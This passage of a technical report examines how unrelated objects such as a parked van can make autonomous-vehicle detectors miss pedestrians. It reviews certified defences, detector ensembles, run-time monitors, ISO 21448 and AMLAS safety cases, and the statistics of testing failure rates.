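| Share of objects certified | About 30% in VOC and 10% in COCO for a distant 1% patch | About 10 to 40 percentage points more than DetectorGuard across the tests |
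| Loss on unaltered images | Less than 1% | About 1% |

If ObjectSeeker added the full 40 points to DetectorGuard's 30% on VOC, it would still leave three in ten objects without a guarantee.

ObjectSeeker also needs a lot of computation. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that it took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. They report that their small detector runs at 66.9 frames per second on an embedded computer. If the same ratio held on that computer, ObjectSeeker would need about 1.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres.

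Wu and colleagues also tested ObjectSeeker on 505 images of traffic lights with digitally added patches. In one version of the attack, the patches succeeded in 72.9% of images without a defence and in 51.2% with ObjectSeeker. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the light, misclassified it or placed its box badly. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to certified objects. If the gap between a patch and a light is very narrow, the evenly spaced lines may all miss it, so any mask that hides the whole patch will also cover part of the light. The same could happen when a van is parked right next to a pedestrian.

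### Why a van or an altered history can fall outside the proof

Patch size is the most obvious limit. A KITTI image is about 1,242 pixels wide and 375 high, so a square patch covering 1% of it is 68 pixels on each side. A van 180 pixels wide and 80 high covers about 3% of the image, so a proof for a 1% patch does not cover it, even if the van looks ordinary. Developers could certify against a larger patch, but fewer objects would probably pass, because larger patches leave fewer useful masks.

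Both proofs also assume that all the changes to the image are inside one patch. A real van may cast a shadow across the road and be reflected in a shop window, so even if the van fits inside the patch, its reflection may not.

The proofs also cover only labelled objects in test images, because the certification procedure requires each object's location. A certified share of 30% means that the guarantee holds for 30% of those objects. Objects on the road have no labels, so a car cannot check whether the guarantee covers a person ahead.

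Both methods analyse a single image, so they don't account for information a detector stores from earlier frames. If the car passed the van two seconds ago, the van is no longer in the image, but it may still affect the detector's memory. ObjectSeeker's masks hide only parts of the current image, so they don't remove that influence. A proof for a detector with memory would also have to cover changes to the earlier frames or to the stored features.

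ObjectSeeker might still prevent some accidental failures that its proof does not cover. Whenever a line separates the van from the woman, blacking out the van's side lets the detector look for her without the van, whatever its size. But a half-black image is unusual, which may itself cause misses. When Zlotnikov and colleagues put objects on plain-coloured backgrounds, misses rose by an average of 13.3% across their five detectors. A matched-pair test could show whether removing the van helps detection more than the black area harms it.

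### Using several detectors

A second detector helps most if it rarely fails in the same scenes as the first. Suppose each detector misses a pedestrian in one scene out of 1,000, and the car accepts a detection from either one. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the pedestrian in one scene out of a million. If the second detector also misses the pedestrian in half of the scenes where the first does, both miss in one scene out of 2,000.

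Shared training data makes the second case more likely. If the training photographs rarely show people standing near vans, both detectors may learn to give such people lower scores, even if their designs differ. Some pedestrians, such as those far away, are also hard for any detector to find, so an unrelated object can cause a miss by lowering their scores only slightly.

Doan and colleagues tested this with groups of 16 detectors, applying the same distant noise to all 16 and searching for a pattern that lowered the group's average score. They report that the attack applies equally to such groups, but give no figures.

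This supports the concern about shared errors, but it does not show that every detector missed the same object. Suppose an image contains one pedestrian. If the noise makes 6 of the 16 detectors miss her and does not affect the other 10, the average score falls from 1 to 0.63. A car that kept every box that any of the 16 detectors produced would still detect her.

AdROD provides clearer evidence that near-copies add little protection. It uses an extra network to generate ten variants of one detector. To make the variants differ, Wu and colleagues penalised similar weights during training and gave each variant its own way of shuffling the pixels within small blocks of the image. They then tested all ten on stop signs with an optimised patch, keeping any box that any variant found.

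| Detectors | Attacks that succeeded | Average precision on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| One, undefended | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Ten, with no added differences | 70.5% | 0.562 |
| Ten, with different weights | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Ten, with different pixel shuffling | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Ten, with both differences | 19.5% | 0.424 |

Ten detectors with no deliberate differences between them all failed together in 70.5% of cases. If each had failed independently 72.8% of the time, all ten would have failed together in only about 4% of cases.

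Keeping every box also added false positives, and the pixel shuffling caused some misses on unaltered images. A more selective way of combining the boxes raised average precision to 0.541 and kept the attack success rate at 19.5%. Running ten variants still took 13 times as long as running one detector, reducing the speed from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. Wu and colleagues also built a version that uses less computation by turning on the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, but it would not help a pedestrian whom the detector had never found.

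AdROD may be less effective against accidental failures. An optimised patch exploits details of one detector's weights, and small differences between detectors can stop it from working. All ten variants start from the same detector and learn from the same COCO photographs, so they may all have learned to associate vans with the absence of people. Wu and colleagues placed their patches on or near the target and did not test ordinary objects elsewhere in the scene.

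Using different types of sensor should make some errors less likely to coincide. A LiDAR detector does not depend on the van's colours. But the van adds many points to the LiDAR data, and the tests of Apollo showed that extra points elsewhere in a scene can make a detector miss a pedestrian. If developers train the camera and LiDAR detectors on recordings of the same streets, both may also learn the same associations. A single learned error can make the system miss the woman if one network merges camera and LiDAR data before detection. With separate detectors, the system can still detect her with LiDAR when the camera detector misses her, provided the software doesn't require both to agree.

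Developers can measure this overlap by running both detectors on the same matched pairs. Suppose each loses 27 people in 1,000 pairs. If the losses were independent, both would lose the same person in fewer than one pair on average. If they lose the same person in 15 pairs, the second detector gives much less protection than it would if the losses were independent.

### Rebuilding a damaged view from history

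Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, use earlier frames to repair a view that fog, a broken camera or an attack has damaged. RESBev is an add-on for detectors that build a bird's-eye-view map. It predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's own movement, then looks in the damaged current map for details to add:

repaired map = predicted map + *α* × details from the current map.

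The network sets *α*, which lies between 0 and 1. Zhuo and colleagues trained it on pairs of consecutive frames. The current frame was always damaged, while the earlier one was sometimes clean and sometimes damaged. The network had to reproduce the map produced from clean versions of the current images.

BEVFormer's nuScenes detection score was 51.8 out of 100 on clean images. Across five kinds of image damage used in training, its average fell to 33.8, and adding RESBev raised it to 51.1. Across five other kinds, including snow and failed cameras, RESBev raised the average from 27.9 to 50.8. RESBev also reduced the speed from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second and increased memory use from 8.4 to 9.8 gigabytes.

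Most of the repaired map comes from RESBev's prediction. In a separate test with LSS, an earlier bird's-eye-view model, maps made from the prediction alone scored 26.7 out of 100 for overlap with the true positions of vehicles, and adding the current images raised the score to 29.0. Relying on the prediction helps when fog hides a car that was visible a moment ago, but it could be a weakness when someone has just come into view.

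Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction cannot anticipate sudden events, such as a car driving into the scene. The current images are supposed to supply this information, but RESBev searches them for details that fit the prediction and suppresses those that look abnormal. A woman stepping out of a doorway does not fit a prediction of an empty kerb, so RESBev might suppress her. The network can raise *α* to give the current images more weight, but the tests do not measure how quickly it does so for a new pedestrian.

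Whether RESBev helps with context-induced failures therefore depends on what the history contains. If the detector found the woman before the van arrived, RESBev may keep the van from causing a missed detection. If she and the van come into view together, RESBev has no earlier record of her to restore. If a departed cyclist has left misleading features in the map, RESBev may carry them forward and use them to decide which current details to keep.

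Zhuo and colleagues tested damaged histories by corrupting 50 frames in a row and using each repaired map to predict the next one. The vehicle overlap score fell by at most 2.2%, so errors from damaged images did not build up much. They did not test histories that look normal but wrongly omit a pedestrian. Their overlap scores cover only vehicles, and their detection score combines several classes, so neither shows how RESBev affects pedestrian detection.

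As a precaution, the car could run a second detector that uses only the current frame and keep the boxes from both detectors, so that earlier frames can add boxes but not remove them. If an old map makes the first detector miss the woman, the second can still detect her. This would require more computation, and a leftover box from the departed cyclist could make the car brake unnecessarily. It also wouldn't help if the van is still in view and makes the second detector miss her too.

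## Detecting the failure while the car is driving

Better training and certified defences still leave some misses, so developers can add a run-time monitor, which checks perception while the car is driving and signals a probable error. DetectorGuard's alert is one such signal. On the road, a monitor has no labels and no view of the same street without the van for comparison, so it has to infer that the detector has missed someone.

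The detector's confidence scores are a poor way to find missed road users, because a missed pedestrian has no box and so no score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to identify LiDAR scans with a missed road user by flagging those whose highest confidence score was low. This did worse than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain more misses but also more objects that score highly.

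Comparisons are more useful. A monitor can compare the detector's current output with its output from a moment earlier, one sensor with another, or the detector's internal activity with its usual pattern. It can also run the detector on an altered copy of the image and compare the two results.

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the LiDAR detects a person-sized cluster of points at the kerb and the camera detector reports nothing there, the cluster could be the woman or a post. Yatbaz and colleagues also note that adding redundant sensors purely for monitoring is not always worth the cost. The four designs below each work with a single type of sensor.

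### Comparing the output with that of half a second ago

A car that was visible ahead half a second ago should usually still be there. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks*, uses this to detect optimised patches that erase most or all of a detector's output. The method, ADAV, calculates the mean squared difference between the 25,200 candidate boxes that YOLOv5s produces for each frame and those it produced half a second earlier. The difference averaged 25.5 between ordinary frames, with a standard deviation of 6.2, and 46.9 when a patch had appeared between the two frames.

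If the difference exceeds a set threshold, ADAV looks for the patch. It calculates how much each pixel contributed to the difference, adds up the contributions within each 20 by 20 pixel square, and covers the squares that stand out with a neutral colour. The detector then runs again on the repaired image.

Mu tested ADAV on 100 driving videos, with and without a digital patch that moved around the picture. ADAV flagged 95% of frames with a large patch and 52% of frames with a small one. The published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged roughly 19% of clean frames. Mu considers false alarms less serious than missed attacks, because after a false alarm the second stage may find nothing suspicious to cover. With ADAV, average precision fell only from 0.46 to 0.44 on clean video and rose from 0.22 to 0.36 under attack.

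The test did not include failures caused by ordinary objects, and a van that makes the detector miss one pedestrian would produce a much weaker signal. The patch raised the difference by about 21. If it erased ten objects that each contributed equally, losing only the pedestrian would add about 2, a third of the standard deviation between ordinary frames. Comparing the final boxes one by one would make the missing pedestrian easier to detect, but it would also raise an alarm whenever someone walked behind a lamp post.

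ADAV also has only half a second to detect that the woman has disappeared from the output. It stores the output of every frame it classifies as clean and uses it as the reference half a second later. If her disappearance doesn't trigger an alarm by then, the reference omits her too, and the two outputs match again.

### Reading the detector's internal activity

TRIM, a monitor built by Yatbaz and colleagues, reads the internal activity of CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, without changing the detector. It does not need an earlier detection of the missed person. CenterPoint turns each scan into many feature maps of the area around the car, and TRIM records each map's mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses 384 maps from the early and middle layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per scan. A small network takes these numbers for four scans covering 1.5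 seconds and estimates the probability that the detector is missing something in the latest scan.

Yatbaz and colleagues trained and tested TRIM on nuScenes. They counted a scan as an error if any road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side had no box of a matching class within 3 metres. By this rule, 15.25% of the 6,019 test scans contained an error.

The main measure is the probability that the monitor gives a random error scan a higher score than a random error-free scan, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TRIM scored 0.704 with four scans and 0.686 with one, so most of the useful information is in the current scan, and the earlier ones add a little. The network takes 0.159 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, plus less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card to compute the statistics.

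Because those statistics summarise whole maps, TRIM can signal that the detector has probably missed something, but not where. The test also didn't separate misses caused by context from other misses. TRIM may mostly recognise difficult scenes, such as ones with many half-hidden or distant objects.

Matched pairs could show whether TRIM also detects context-induced failures. A tester would run TRIM on pairs in which the van's presence makes the detector miss the woman, and on pairs in which the detector still finds her when the van is present. If alarms increased equally in both groups, TRIM would be responding to the van and not to the missed pedestrian.

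### False alarms per hour

Engineers set a monitor's threshold by choosing what share of errors it may miss. A lower miss rate means more false alarms. If the sensor delivers *f* frames per second, a share *e* of them contain an error, and the monitor wrongly flags a share *a* of the rest, then

false alarms per hour = 3,600 × *f* × (1 − *e*) × *a*.

In TRIM's test, *f* is 2 and *e* is 0.1525. An hour therefore has 7,200 scans, of which 1,098 contain an error and 6,102 do not.

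| Errors the monitor misses | False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Correct alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 1,458 | 549 | 27% |
| 20% | 50.2% | 3,063 | 878 | 22% |
| 10% | 64.2% | 3,917 | 988 | 20% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 4,631 | 1,043 | 18% |

An alarm that went off at random would be correct 15% of the time, so at a 5% miss rate TRIM is only slightly better than chance. Consecutive scans look alike, so many of these false alarms would come in groups. But even in groups of ten, there would be 463 groups an hour, or about one every eight seconds. To produce only one false alarm an hour at this frame rate, a monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.016%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as an addition to other evidence that needs little computation, not as a standalone alarm.

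The problem is worse for context-induced failures, because they are probably much rarer than misses in general. In the earlier fleet illustration, each car had one such failure every 500 hours. A monitor that caught all of them but gave one false alarm an hour would give 500 false alarms for every correct one.

If the car braked hard at every alarm, it would endanger the people behind it. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h with another car one second behind. If the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first while going about 32 km/h faster. Frequent false alarms also give developers a reason to restrict braking, as Uber did with its one-second delay before the Tempe crash.

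### Comparing the live image with an altered copy

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) applies metamorphic relations while a vehicle is moving. The vehicle is a small rover, which a network steers around a track marked with coloured tape. The monitor, MarMot, alters a copy of each camera image and runs the network on both versions.

The relation that worked best on the rover compares the original image with its mirror image, which should produce exactly the opposite steering. If the network steers 0.20 to the right for the original and 0.05 to the left for the mirror image, the uncertainty score is 0.15. Four other relations darken the image, increase its contrast, add noise or blur it, which should hardly change the steering.

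To ignore brief spikes, MarMot adds up the last ten scores with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. It raises an alarm when the total is more than 10% above the highest value recorded during seven normal laps. This smoothing can delay the alarm, because after a sudden, lasting jump in the score, the total reaches only 34% of its new level after one frame and 71% after four. At ten frames per second, the alarm could easily come 0.4 seconds late, and in the earlier braking example the total gap could be no longer than 0.5 seconds for a car at 50 km/h.

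Ayerdi and colleagues tested the rover on two circuits, disturbing it with faulty networks, digitally corrupted images, and physical changes such as obstacles or a bright light. The table shows how often the mirror relation raised an alarm on each circuit.

| Disturbance | Runs in which the rover left the track | Runs in which it stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network | 100% and 100% | 53% and 23% |
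| Digital corruption | 35% and 65% | 50% and 8% |
| Physical change | 44% and 56% | 22% and 44% |
| None | – | 0% and 10% |

With digital corruption on the first circuit, alarms were more common in the harmless runs than in the failures. The harmless runs had milder corruption, but they lasted a full lap, which gave the monitor more time to raise an alarm. In the failures, the rover left the track after about seven seconds.

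The experiments involved lane keeping, so they provide no evidence about missed pedestrians. A developer could apply the mirror relation to a detector by requiring it to find the mirrored woman in the mirrored street. But the van is in the mirrored street too, and if it causes the detector to miss her in both versions, the results agree and the check raises no alarm.

A better relation for this failure would remove the unrelated object. The monitor could black out the van in the live image and run the detector again, much as ObjectSeeker does with its masks. If a pedestrian appears only in the masked image, the van may have been causing the detector to miss them. But checking 20 objects in every frame at ten frames per second would take 200 extra detector runs a second. Checking one object per frame would take only ten, but the monitor would then check each object only once every two seconds.

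If a detector has a learned memory, running it on the altered copy would also change that memory. Ayerdi and colleagues therefore suggest keeping one memory for the real images and another for the altered copies.

### Looking again where an object would matter

Drivers check their blind spot before changing lanes because a car there would change what they do, even if they have no reason to think there is one. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, apply this idea to camera perception. (They are not the team that tested Apollo's LiDAR detector.) Their method, decision-guided speculative perception or DGSP, works in steps:

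1. A detector runs on a small copy of the camera image, 320 pixels along its longer side. From the result, a simple controller chooses to keep its speed, slow down or brake hard.
2. The software inserts a hypothetical vehicle at each point of a grid on the ground ahead and recalculates the action. It marks every position where the action would change.
3. The detector runs again on that part of the image, cut from a version 960 pixels along its longer side. It also rechecks the detections that justify the current action, since one of them might be false.
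4. If the new detections create more areas to check, the software repeats the process, for up to three rounds in total.

For an object *r* metres ahead and a car speed of *v* metres per second, the controller requires a deceleration of at least

*v*² / (2(*r* − 2 − 0.4*v*)).

The car slows down when the result reaches 1.0 m/s² and brakes hard at 3.5 m/s². At 30 km/h, it would slow down for an object less than about 40 metres ahead and brake hard for one less than about 15 metres ahead. A car that is keeping its speed therefore has to check about 40 metres of road, while one that is already slowing has to check only the nearest 15. DGSP adds a margin to these distances, so it searches somewhat further.

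Across three driving datasets, DGSP processed about a quarter of the pixels and chose the same action as a detector running on the whole 960-pixel image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. It also recovered 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that required braking but that the detector had missed in the small image. DGSP did not recover most of the rest because the detector could not find them even in the larger image. Among pedestrians and cyclists, it recovered only 24% to 45%.

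On nuScenes, a car using DGSP would have braked without need 41 times in 9,181 frames, or about 32 times an hour at two frames per second. The rate was about 51 an hour with the whole 960-pixel image and about 165 with the small image. With DGSP, the car would also have failed to brake in 48 of the 147 episodes that required it, compared with 45 for the whole image. These rates come from a basic controller that estimates distances with one camera, so they are a poor guide to how commercial cars would perform.

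DGSP recovers objects that the detector misses because of low resolution. Pham and colleagues did not test it on context-induced misses, but it could also help with those, because a crop can exclude the van. They note that cropping changes the context. Only 63% to 73% of the boxes from the crops closely matched boxes from the whole image, though boxes cut off at the edge of a crop explain some of the difference. They treat the mismatch as an error to reduce, because DGSP is supposed to reproduce the action that the whole image would produce. If the van makes the detector miss the woman in the whole image, reproducing that action means driving on. A version for context-induced failures would instead leave nearby objects out of the crop on purpose and keep any pedestrian detected in either the crop or the whole image.

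The controller also considers only objects within 1.2 metres of the centre of the car's path. It therefore ignores a woman who is waiting at the kerb or walking towards that strip from three metres away. A planner that predicted people's movements would respond to hypothetical pedestrians at the kerb too, but the detector would then have to check a larger part of the image.

### Pedestrians who never had a box

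A monitor that compares successive outputs depends on the earlier output being right. The table shows four invented cases for a monitor that compares the current bounding boxes around pedestrians with those from half a second earlier.

| What happened | Pedestrian box half a second ago | Pedestrian box now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector found the woman and lost her when the van arrived | Yes | No | Correct alarm, for up to half a second |
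| The woman and the van came into view together, and the detector never found her | No | No | No alarm |
| The car has passed the van, but the detector's memory of it still hides the woman | No | No | No alarm |
| The detector mistook a litter bin for a pedestrian and has now corrected itself | Yes, but false | No | False alarm |

The second case is the most dangerous because the monitor, like the tracker, protects only people whom the detector has already found.

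In the third case, the two outputs agree because they come from the same faulty memory. To notice the error, the monitor would have to compare the main detector's output with that of the current-frame detector suggested earlier as a precaution.

TRIM and DGSP can respond to a person the detector has never drawn a box around, but they have other weaknesses. TRIM learned from the detector's past errors and may not recognise a kind of error that was rare among them. DGSP checks the right place only if the planner would react to someone there, and it uses the same detector for the second check.

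### What the car can do after an alarm

Ayerdi and colleagues list three possible responses: handing control to a human driver, slowing down, and stopping. Handing over control requires a driver who is paying attention. The operator in Tempe was not, and a driverless taxi has no driver. Stopping can be dangerous in traffic, and even pulling over can injure someone if the software has misclassified the situation, as in the San Francisco crash.

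Slowing down gently is less risky. One second of braking at 2 m/s² reduces the speed from 50 to 43 km/h and the stopping distance in the earlier example from 23 to about 18 metres. If the car kept braking at that rate, and the driver one second behind again took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 6 m/s², the gap between them would shrink by only about 3.4 metres. But a car that did this every eight seconds would be unpleasant to ride in and hard for other drivers to predict.

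If an alarm includes a location, the car can respond more precisely. It can run the detector again on that part of the image, with the van masked or cropped out, without the passengers noticing. If the second run finds the woman, the planner can treat her like any other pedestrian. If it finds nobody but the evidence is still unclear, the planner can act as if someone might be there. Pham and colleagues mention planners that already place phantom road users in areas the sensors cannot see. With a phantom pedestrian at the kerb, the car would pass slowly enough to stop.

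A car can tolerate many more false alarms when they trigger a second look than when they trigger hard braking, because an unnecessary second look does little harm. But using TRIM to decide when to take a second look would save little computation. At a 5% miss rate, TRIM would flag 79% of all scans, so the car might as well take a second look every time.

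## Arguing in a safety case that the risk is acceptable

Retraining, extra detectors and monitors will not stop every context-induced miss, so someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough before a car carries passengers. Developers set out their judgment in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

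A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path". The developer supplies evidence, such as test results, design documents and driving records, and an argument for why it supports the claim. Suppose a detector found 9,990 of 10,000 pedestrians in test images. The developer still has to argue that the images resemble the streets where the car will drive, and that missing 10 people in 10,000 is tolerable.

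### Where the van fits in ISO 21448

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from faulty hardware and software. It helps little here because no part of the car is broken when the van makes the detector miss the woman. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain lighting.

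In the standard's terms, the detector's dependence on surroundings is a functional insufficiency, the van at the left-hand kerb is the triggering condition, and the car driving on towards a visible pedestrian is the hazardous behaviour. Developers first test the hazardous scenarios they already know about, then look for unknown ones. A scenario revealed by a failed matched pair then counts as known.

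*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) states that ISO 21448 explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. The standard therefore covers a missed detection caused by a parked van, but not one caused by a poster in the same place that was optimised to fool the detector, even if both result from the same weakness in the detector.

As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, a developer must assess the remaining risk whenever a hazard could injure someone and people could not generally control it. Both conditions hold for a driverless taxi that fails to brake for a pedestrian. The developer then needs a criterion for acceptable risk. Under a positive risk balance, the car's safety benefits must outweigh the new risks it introduces, so a car that prevents many crashes could pass even if it sometimes hits people whom any human driver would have seen. Under another common principle, risk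 must be as low as reasonably practicable, so the same car could fail if a cheap change to its training would stop it from hitting those people.

### What the standards require of a learned detector

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both standards to components that use AI. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, developers must:

- derive safety requirements for the AI component and link each one to requirements for its data
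- analyse what could cause errors
- test the component both alone and inside the whole system
- monitor it in operation and approve it again after any modification.

In the example of the woman and the van, one requirement could be that adding a parked vehicle makes the detector miss no more than one in 10,000 visible pedestrians. The linked data requirement would be for street scenes with and without parked vehicles, in many positions.

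This process doesn't guarantee that anyone will write that requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example for a component that checks whether the car is on a road where hands-free driving is allowed. Their robustness requirement allows accuracy to fall by less than 1% under satellite-positioning errors of up to 5 metres, noisy camera frames, and light to moderate rain or fog. These conditions all degrade the sensor data. A developer who copied them for a pedestrian detector would have no requirement about unrelated objects.

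UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case and leaves the choice of tests and thresholds largely to the developer. Nolte and Salem (2025) warn that overlapping standards with contradictory definitions of "safety" or of an "AI-based system" can put companies at a disadvantage in tightly regulated markets such as the EU.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers more detailed instructions for the learned component. It has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence, from the system's safety requirements to a log of its errors.

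### SMIRK, a safety case for an empty road

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and published the full safety case. When SMIRK's radar finds an object the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks whether it is a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The right-hand column below suggests what developers would have to add to cover unrelated objects.

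| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did | What unrelated objects would add |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Named two hazards, missed pedestrians and needless braking; allowed one pedestrian at most and no other object | Parked vehicles, street furniture and other people |
| Requirements | Limited misses to 7% within 50 metres | A limit on misses that an added object causes |
| Data | Simulated 4,928 runs with eight human figures, one person at a time | The same runs with and without each object |
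| Learning | Trained YOLOv5 and set its confidence threshold to 0.448 | A check of that threshold on matched pairs |
| Verification | Had engineers who had not built the detector test it on 208,884 new images | Matched pairs with objects absent from training |
| Deployment | Ran 25 pedestrian scenarios with the complete system | Drives in which an object appears, or has just gone |

SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

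A context-induced failure cannot occur in SMIRK's permitted conditions, because they include no unrelated object. Narrowing the conditions is a legitimate way to make a claim true, and Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* recommends it because no training set can cover everything that happens on the road. But its suggested limits are a pedestrian's height, their distance from the car and how much of them is hidden. A van across the road could still make the detector miss a pedestrian who meets all three.

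Extending SMIRK to an ordinary street would undermine its handling of anomalies as well as its list of permitted objects. The anomaly detector reduced false positives from 0.21 to 0.015 per hundred images, but raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. It examines the camera image, so an unfamiliar van might make it reject an image in which YOLOv5 had correctly found the woman. SMIRK would then keep rejecting her, because any object it rejects once stays rejected in later frames. Borg and colleagues justify this rule by pointing out that only one object ever appears, which would no longer be true with a van in the scene.

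The 7% limit would not apply to a driverless taxi either. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because SMIRK only assists a driver, who can still brake.

Publishing the case in full also lets outsiders check it. One requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame, so at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses. The complete system fails this requirement with a rate of 2.3%, but it passes in the results table, which uses a limit of 3%.

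### A sample argument from hazard to evidence

The argument below is for an invented driverless taxi that operates in one city, by day, at up to 50 km/h. The top claim is that unrelated objects cause no more than one crash with a pedestrian per million hours of driving. This limit is a tenth of an average German driver's overall accident rate, which leaves room for accidents with other causes. If the taxi passes 200 pedestrians an hour, as in the earlier fleet illustration, the limit is equivalent to at most one crash per 200 million pedestrians passed.

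| Part of the argument | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An unrelated object can make the car miss a visible pedestrian and drive on | Hazard analysis; published experiments; the detector's own failed pairs |
| Frequency | This happens with at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 | 30,000 independent matched pairs without a violation |
| Consequence | At most 1 in 20,000 of these misses ends in a crash | 60,000 independent simulated drives with an injected miss and no crash |
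| Representativeness | The tested streets, objects and misses resemble those the taxi will meet | Recordings and traffic counts from the city; realism checks |
| Change | The other claims stay true after launch | New tests after every software change; reports of misses on the road |

Multiplying 10,000 by 20,000 gives the required 200 million. Each of the two test results has 95% confidence, so the combined figure has at least 90%, provided the claim about representativeness is true.

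The consequence claim is very demanding. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier braking example could tolerate a detection gap of only half a second. If 1 miss in 100 came at a critical moment and lasted too long, unrelated objects could not be allowed to cause the detector to miss more than 1 pedestrian in 2 million. Showing that would take 6 million independent pairs, so a developer would more likely try to show that the tracker, a second sensor or a monitor catches most of these misses.

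The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the tests represent the taxi's encounters. Suppose 99% of those encounters resemble the tests and never produce a miss. The other 1% involve something the tests left out, such as market stalls or carnival floats, and there the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100. Those encounters alone bring the overall miss rate to 1 in 10,000, which is the whole allowance. Running another 30,000 pairs of the same kind would not reveal this.

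### How many tests are enough

With 50 types of object, 20 positions and 100 types of scene, there are

50 × 20 × 100 = 100,000

combinations. At ten seconds each, a simulator running in real time would need about 12 days to go through them. For the earlier-frame form of the failure, order matters too. If the car first passes another object, which can also be any of the 50 types in any of the 20 positions, there are 100 million combinations, and the same simulator would need almost 32 years. This still leaves out differences between pedestrians, weather and lighting.

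To bound only the average violation rate, a tester does not have to try every combination. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for matched pairs, a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a violation. The rule works because, if the true violation rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* trials pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A single violation raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

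The bound applies to the average failure rate over everything the tester sampled. If all 100,000 combinations were equally common, 10 of them could fail every time and the average rate would be 1 in 10,000. A taxi that passes the same bakery van outside the same school each morning might meet one of those 10 every day.

#### Pairs from the same recording

The rule also requires independent trials. As with the Apollo frames, matched pairs from one recording are usually too alike to count separately.

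A large number of images can come from relatively few separate runs. The 208,884 images in SMIRK's verification set come from 1,888 simulated runs, or about 111 images per run, and contain only three human figures. When Borg and colleagues split their training data, they kept frames from the same video together so that near-identical images would not end up in both training and validation.

A standard correction for such groups is

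effective number of pairs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of pairs from each recording and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same recording. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The table applies the formula to 30,000 pairs from 300 recordings, with no violations.

| Correlation within a recording | Effective number of pairs | Approximate upper bound on the violation rate |
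|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,075 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | 594 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the bound. When no pair fails, the tester cannot estimate the correlation from the pass-or-fail results, but the confidence scores are more informative. If the van lowers the woman's score by similar amounts throughout each recording but by very different amounts in different recordings, the pairs within a recording are strongly correlated.

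#### Choosing tests instead of drawing them at random

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of factor values instead of every full combination. In the example, this takes 5,000 tests. The tester runs each object once in each type of scene and rotates the positions so that every position also occurs with every object and every scene. This finds any failure that depends on only two factors, such as one that occurs with a van anywhere in a shopping street. But the 5,000 tests include only 5% of the full combinations, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that they include a failure that needs a van at the left-hand kerb in a shopping street.

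Borg and colleagues used this method to cut 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction to 25 scenarios. These cannot cover every pair of values, although the paper states that they do. Six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions alone form 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The pedestrian heads straight towards the car in only one of the 25 scenarios.

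Search-based testing uses earlier results to choose the next test. MultiTest used this method and found 50% more missed objects in 3D detection than random placement did. Borg and colleagues see search-based testing as a useful addition to a systematic grid because it can pinpoint weaknesses.

Like MetaOD's close placement of objects, both methods help find failures but do not measure how common those failures are. They also choose only from the factors someone has listed, so they will never include market stalls if nobody lists them. A developer therefore needs targeted tests to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate. The developer must keep that sample out of retraining, because AMLAS requires verification data that has not influenced training in any way.

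### What regulators require in late 2026

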